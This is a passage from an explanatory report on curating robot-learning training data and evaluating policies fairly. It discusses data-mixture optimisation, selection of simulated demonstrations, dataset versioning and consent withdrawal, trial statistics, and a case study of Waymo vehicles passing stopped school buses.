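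Re-Mix sets the shares by optimisation. Hejna and colleagues first train a reference model with shares set by size. They then train a second model and, as it learns, give more weight to sources with a high excess loss:

excess loss = the model's loss on a source − the reference model's loss on the same source.

The average shares from this run become the shares for the final policy.

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), a version of the method that needs less compute, gives an example of why the reference matters. The demonstrations in source A are so noisy that no model can get its loss below 0.90, and both models have already reached that level. On source B, the reference model has a loss of 0.50 and the new model 0.60. Although A has the higher loss, more training on it would not lower that loss. The excess losses are 0 for A and 0.10 for B, so B gets the larger share.

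ProMix also prevents one source from getting almost all the weight. With its settings, and if the losses stayed fixed, each source's share would be proportional to e^(excess loss/0.1). B would get e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as A, or about 73% of the total. Using the plain losses instead would give A e³ ≈ 20 times as much weight as B, or about 95% of the total. In an experiment without this safeguard, the search put almost all the weight on one source, and the success rate in the worst-performing task category was 48.7%, compared with 68.5% for the full method.

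Inconsistent units can distort the optimisation too. Hejna and colleagues combined real Bridge V2 recordings with a source whose actions were random numbers. When the real actions were on a smaller scale than the random ones, the random source received 94% of the weight. After they adjusted the real actions to match the random ones in average and spread, the random source's share fell to 16%.

The table shows the shares for 11 datasets from Open X-Embodiment.

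| Source | By size | By hand | Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge V2 | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| UR5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Six others | 7.0% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Re-Mix halved the training mix's share of Kuka, a dataset that a robot collected by itself and that may contain poorer actions. On real robots, the resulting policy outperformed one with shares set by size by 38 percentage points on average, and one with shares set by hand by 32 points. Each task had only 10 trials. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the data, the average success rates on four tasks were 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for shares set by hand and 37.5% for shares set by size. But applying Re-Mix to scenes within the full Bridge V2 dataset made no notable difference.

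Giving Toto a larger share may have been a mistake, even though it helped. Hejna and colleagues suspect that Re-Mix favoured Toto because its distribution of actions is unusual, and they warn that favouring data for this reason isn't always desirable. Re-Mix also requires training on the full data twice before training the final policy.

ProMix reduces that cost by searching with a model of 15 million trainable parameters. The search takes 11 GPU-hours, while Sima and colleagues estimate 192 for a Re-Mix search with a 7-billion-parameter policy. They compared average success rates on 9,500 episodes from Open X-Embodiment:

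| How the shares were set | Success rate |
|---|---|
| By size | 64.1% |
| Equal for every source | 68.4% |
| By hand | 70.3% |
| Re-Mix, as reimplemented by Sima and colleagues | 74.8% |
| ProMix | 76.2% |

The last two results are within the margin of error. Setting shares by size probably did worst because half the episodes showed a robot wiping a table. The protocol implies 1,500 real-robot trials per method on five types of robot, but the paper gives few details about how the researchers ran them, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. *Re-Mix* also uses "uniform" to mean shares set by size, while *ProMix* uses it to mean equal shares.

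### Choosing simulated demonstrations

A simulator can easily produce thousands of demonstrations, but its physics and images differ from the real world, so some may teach movements that fail on a real robot. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selecting among simulated demonstrations helps.

The TUCO experiments used 1,200 simulated demonstrations and 10 successful real attempts by a policy pretrained in simulation for each of three tasks. Like CUPID, TUCO uses influence scores, here to estimate how much each simulated demonstration would raise the probability of each real success. It then favours demonstrations that help overall and differ from those already chosen.

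For example, suppose three demonstrations have influences of (4, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) on three real successes. Each demonstration's influences add up to 6, so CUPID would rank them equally. TUCO subtracts the average influence of 2, which leaves (2, −1, −1) twice and (−1, 2, −1) once. After selecting the first demonstration, it ranks the third above the second, because the second supports the same successes as the first in the same proportions.

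The researchers trained new policies on the 10 real successes plus different sets of simulated demonstrations, and tested each policy 40 times per task.

| Simulated demonstrations added | Insert a peg | Stack a cube | "CupCake" task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 35% | 0% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40% | 20% |
| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75% | 100% |

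TUCO averaged 85.8%, compared with 25.8% for both the full set and the random selection, although its lead over random selection in cube stacking wasn't statistically significant. In CuraEval, no selection clearly beat the full data. One likely reason for the difference is that CuraEval's demonstrations came from the same simulated environment as its tests, so a successful demonstration was rarely misleading.

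Most of TUCO's benefit seems to come from the influence scores rather than from avoiding repetition. In transfers between two simulators, the full method beat the influence ranking alone by only 2.1 points on average. TUCO needs some real successes to start with, so it can't help with a task the robot always fails.

### Recording which data trained which model

If a developer corrects a camera delay in the dataset and retrains the policy, the new policy may do better because of the correction or because of some other change. To tell which, the developer needs to know exactly what data each policy was trained on. A dataset version should therefore be a fixed list of episodes, together with their labels, the conversions applied to them and the share of data from each source. Any correction should create a new version, and the developer should record which version was used to train each saved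 policy.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about their training data. Shukor and colleagues list the community datasets they used. *REKI* (2026) releases its whole pipeline, from data curation to deployment, so that others can change the data mixture and keep everything else the same. A list of names is less reliable because an owner can edit or delete a public dataset, so a developer should also store each dataset's version number and a checksum, a short code that changes if the files do.

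Each episode also needs a record of where it came from, what the person in it agreed to, and when any licence ends. For purchased footage, the record should include any exclusive rights.

### Removing an episode

Suppose an operator withdraws consent for 300 recordings that are already part of a larger dataset. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Find the recordings.** The dataset should contain only an anonymous operator code, so somebody has to keep the matching names separately and securely.
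2. **Find everything made from them.** This includes shortened clips and synthetic variations like those in OXE-AugE, which still show the original movements.
3. **Block their return.** A public collection may still contain the recordings, and the next import would bring them back unless the program checks a list of removed episodes.
4. **Create a new version.** Removing 300 episodes can change the average and spread used to rescale actions, as well as the share of each source.
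5. **Trace the models.** Some may have learned from the recordings indirectly. π0.7, for example, trained on attempts by π*0.6 specialists, so a demonstration that taught a specialist may also have affected π0.7.
6. **Decide whether to retrain.** Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

To be certain of removing the recordings' effect, the developer has to retrain from a checkpoint that was never trained on them. This is manageable if the recordings were used only for fine-tuning, but if they were in the pretraining set, the developer has to repeat pretraining. A low influence score might indicate that the 300 recordings barely affected the model, but it doesn't remove whatever effect they had. Consent forms and licences should therefore specify whether withdrawal covers existing models or only future training.

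### Why it is hard to call a task new

Records of this kind can show which episodes a model trained on, but not whether a test task was new to it. Ai and colleagues kept the robot's own attempts at their generalisation tests out of π0.7's training data. They also collected no robot demonstrations of some test tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They still couldn't say for certain which tasks were unseen, because the dataset contains so many scenes and behaviours that a related skill could appear under a different label or as a small part of another task. Similar appliances did appear in other contexts, both in the videos of people and in data from outside the company.

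Searching the instructions for "air fryer" would miss a recording labelled "clean the kitchen" in which somebody briefly opens one. Searching the images as well would find more of these cases, but the developer would still have to decide what counts as air fryer data. Pulling out an air fryer's basket is much like opening a drawer, so a model that has opened many drawers has already practised most of the movement.

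Reporting what was missing from the training data, such as the object, the robot or the combination of steps, is therefore more informative than calling a task "unseen". π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The gap suggests that the new tasks and pairings were less familiar, even if parts of them weren't new.

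## Testing whether the model learned the intended behaviour

A developer who knows what was missing from the training data can test the model on that. The result may still mislead if the test is too small or if the person scoring it hopes one model will score higher.

### Running a fair comparison

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a new policy for folding shirts and wants to know whether it is better than the old one. A fair test has six steps.

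1. Before the first trial, write down what counts as success, the time limit, the number of trials and the comparison that will decide the question.
2. Prepare the starting scenes, including some with shirts, tables or lighting that the training data lacks.
3. Run both policies from every scene, in random order.
4. Hide from the evaluator which policy is running.
5. Ask somebody else to rescore a sample of the trials.
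6. Retest older skills, such as folding towels.

Developers need to fix the number of trials before a test starts because results fluctuate as trials accumulate. A developer who checks the results five times during a test, and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, has about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that two equally good policies differ.

Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is a good example of careful testing. The researchers pretrained large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of recordings. They then fine-tuned these models on single tasks and compared them with policies trained only on those tasks. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation, generally with 50 real or 200 simulated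 trials per policy for each task and condition.

On the real robots, every policy ran once from the same starting scene, in random order, before the evaluator set up the next scene, so a change in the light would affect all the policies about equally. To recreate a scene, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera image lined up with a picture of the intended layout. The evaluator never knew which policy was running.

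Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, so the results could distinguish a policy that almost succeeded from one that did nothing. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases, or about one in a set of 50 trials, and about the individual questions in 6.3%.

The time limit also affected the success rate. Policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation, where each trial had a time limit. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real trials, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

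The tests under unfamiliar conditions used robot stations that were absent from the fine-tuning data, at least five new versions of each important object, and extra clutter. The simulated tests changed the lighting, camera positions and textures. Of the 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned models clearly outperformed the single-task policies on 3 under familiar conditions and on 10 under changed ones. Testing only under familiar conditions would have missed much of the benefit of pretraining.

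### What 18 successes in 20 trials show

If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its true success rate could easily be 75% or 95%. The Toyota researchers calculate the uncertainty by assuming at first that every success rate is equally likely. After 18 successes and 2 failures, the plausibility of a true rate *p* is proportional to

*p*¹⁸ × (1 − *p*)².

The most plausible success rate is 90%. A rate of 70% is about a tenth as plausible, and 50% is less than a thousandth as plausible. The middle 95% of the total plausibility lies between about 70% and 97%. This range narrows slowly with more trials.

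| Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% |

A comparison of two policies carries the uncertainty in both success rates. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and the new one in 18 of 20. If the 32 successes were divided at random between the two sets of trials, the split would be at least this uneven about 24% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that the new policy is better.

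Testing both policies on the same starting scenes makes the comparison more sensitive, because the evaluator can focus on the scenes where the results differ. Suppose that out of 50 scenes, both policies succeed in 33, both fail in 3, only the new policy succeeds in 12, and only the old one succeeds in 2. If the policies were equally good, each of the 14 scenes with different results would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time.

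With three policies, there are three pairs to compare, so the Toyota researchers would allow each pair a third of the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, or 1.7%. The new policy would still pass. They also use a paired test designed for checking results as they come in, so they can stop early without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because many of the effects in their own study were visible only with more trials than usual. Even their intervals each describe only one trained model, and training again on the same data could produce a better or worse one. Reporting only the best of several checkpoints, as CuraEval did at first, also biases the results.

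### What 300 encounters without a failure show

Some failures are too rare to appear in 50 trials. If a car illegally passes 1% of the stopped school buses it meets, the chance that it passes none in 300 independent encounters is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%.

After 300 encounters without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet that met 500 stopped school buses every school day would illegally pass about five of them each day.

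The calculation also assumes that the test encounters resemble those on the road. Driving past the same bus 300 times in an empty car park would reveal little about how the model handles a bus at dusk with its stop arm half hidden by a lorry. Developers have to search for such cases, as they do when labelling rare classes.

### Rechecking old skills

A regression test runs a fixed set of old cases on every new version to check whether fine-tuning has damaged an old skill. In one simulated task from the Toyota study, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, worse than the same model before fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. It didn't freeze this way when the researchers changed the lighting and textures, so testing only under those harder conditions would have missed the problem.

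Developers also need to check the model's behaviour after trying to fix a problem. Some of the Toyota demonstrations began with frames in which the robot barely moved, and policies trained on them had trouble getting started. In simulation, removing these frames helped the single-task policies, but the general-purpose model then more often started tasks that nobody had requested. Similarly, a developer who removes one folding error, as was done with RECAP, should retest the robot on other clothes.

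A set of old cases also has to cover more than the part of the system that changed, as Waymo's experience with school buses shows.

### Waymo and stopped school buses in 2025

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, and the software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA, the software already included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

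By this account, a change in how the software predicted other vehicles made it behave wrongly around school buses. The new software might have passed a test that measured only the accuracy of those predictions. A regression test with a stopped school bus and another vehicle waiting nearby would have been more likely to find the problem.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

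Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's reply of 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

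Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet, but a missing update can't explain an incident on 1 December, after the rollout had finished. The district told Waymo that a car had passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but added no further repair, because they all already had the new software. Waymo's filing listed 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November.

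In December, Waymo also collected data in tests with the district's school buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, 2026).

### The incidents after the fix

Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News. The best-documented new incident occurred on 12 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers.

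An empty Waymo car was driving towards a school bus on an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hit.

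Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. A model trained on recordings of ordinary traffic on that street could have learned to do the same.

A week later, on 19 January, another Waymo passed a bus with its stop arm extended while children waited to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026 to find out whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the filing that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

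### Did the fix reduce the rate?

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the behaviour continued, but not necessarily at the same rate. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards could be up to a year. Waymo's fleet may also have encountered more buses per week after the fix.

Austin's school district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and five more in total by mid-January. If about six of those eight weeks were school weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine violations. Even at that rate, there would be about a 12% chance of five or fewer, so the fix may have helped, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

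Waymo's statement about citations has a different weakness, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. The first known case in September 2025 didn't lead to one. The months since March also include the summer holidays. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman writes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras that record passing cars, while Atlanta depends on people noticing. The absence of citations is still encouraging, but a count of violations in Waymo's own recordings would be better evidence.

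Waymo said its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman made a rough estimate that they were perhaps ten times worse. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025, along with the software version in each incident, but the figures aren't public.

The problem may also have begun before the August release. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the release can't have caused any that came before it.

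### Finding out which part failed

An illegal pass can have at least four causes. The car may fail to detect the signals, apply the wrong rule, give another goal priority over the right rule, or receive a wrong answer from a person. Developers can tell these causes apart by changing one part at a time and rerunning the same scene.

| Possible cause | What the log would show | Test |
|---|---|---|
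| Perception | The car records the lights as off or the stop arm as in | Replay the sensor data and compare the output with checked labels; repeat with a real bus at other angles and in other light |
| Rule | The signals are right, but the car sees no duty to stop | Give the software the correct signals on different roads, including divided ones and side streets, and check what it says the law requires |
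| Planning | The car recognises the duty to stop, then drives on | Keep the signals and rule correct, and run the scene with and without a vehicle waiting behind |
| Human answer | The car waits until a reply arrives, then drives on | Replay the scene with the replies "yes" and "no" and with no reply; separately, show remote workers scenes with known answers and count their errors |

Waymo's explanation for the 2025 incidents fits the planning row, with a change in prediction as the trigger. Its November fix stopped the car from prioritising getting out of the way over its duty to wait. On 12 January, the car was already waiting, apparently uncertain about the signals, when the wrong answer led it to proceed. If that is all that happened, the fix could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident.

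The human answer may not have been the only fault. The car needed human help, and its software let one mistaken reply override a stop. A developer could improve perception so that the car needs help less often, show the worker a clearer image, or keep the car stopped until its own cameras confirm that the arm is in. Testing each change separately would show which helps most.

Human errors can matter even if they are uncommon. Suppose a car asks for help at 10% of stopped buses and the workers answer wrongly 2% of the time. If every wrong answer leads to an illegal pass, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%, or one in 500 encounters, even with perfect planning. A test with 300 encounters would have a 55% chance of finding no failures. Testing the workers directly would be faster, since 300 questions would produce about six wrong answers.

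NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the evidence needed to distinguish the possible causes of the incidents. It requested video of the incidents and of any remote assistance, the car's planned paths, and its predictions of what other road users would do. It also asked what criteria the software and the remote workers use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus. Waymo's answers would probably explain most of the incidents, but they aren't public.

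### What happens to the new data

Waymo hasn't said publicly how it used the recordings from the December tests with the district. It could have trained a perception model on them, used them to test the planning software, or both. If it used the same recordings for training and testing, a good score might show only that the model had learned those particular buses and positions.

Waymo has also not made public whether it turns remote workers' answers into training labels. If it used the answer from 12 January without checking it, a model would learn that a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms has no active signals. A reviewer could catch such errors by comparing each answer with the whole recording, since later frames often show the arm folding in, which proves that it was out before. The reviewer could then keep only the confirmed answers for training.

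Once developers have found and fixed the cause, they can turn the incident into a regression test and run it on every release, varying the road, the light, the traffic behind the car and the remote worker's answer. They also need tests for the opposite error. A car that has learned to wait longer for school buses should still make way for an ambulance, and it shouldn't wait indefinitely behind an empty bus parked with its lights off.

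Related situations belong in the same set. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 over two further faults. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Staying stopped for a police officer resembles waiting for a school bus, because in both cases the car has to stay still until a temporary signal ends, even if the road looks clear. A developer whose car failed in one of these two situations would have good reason to test the other.
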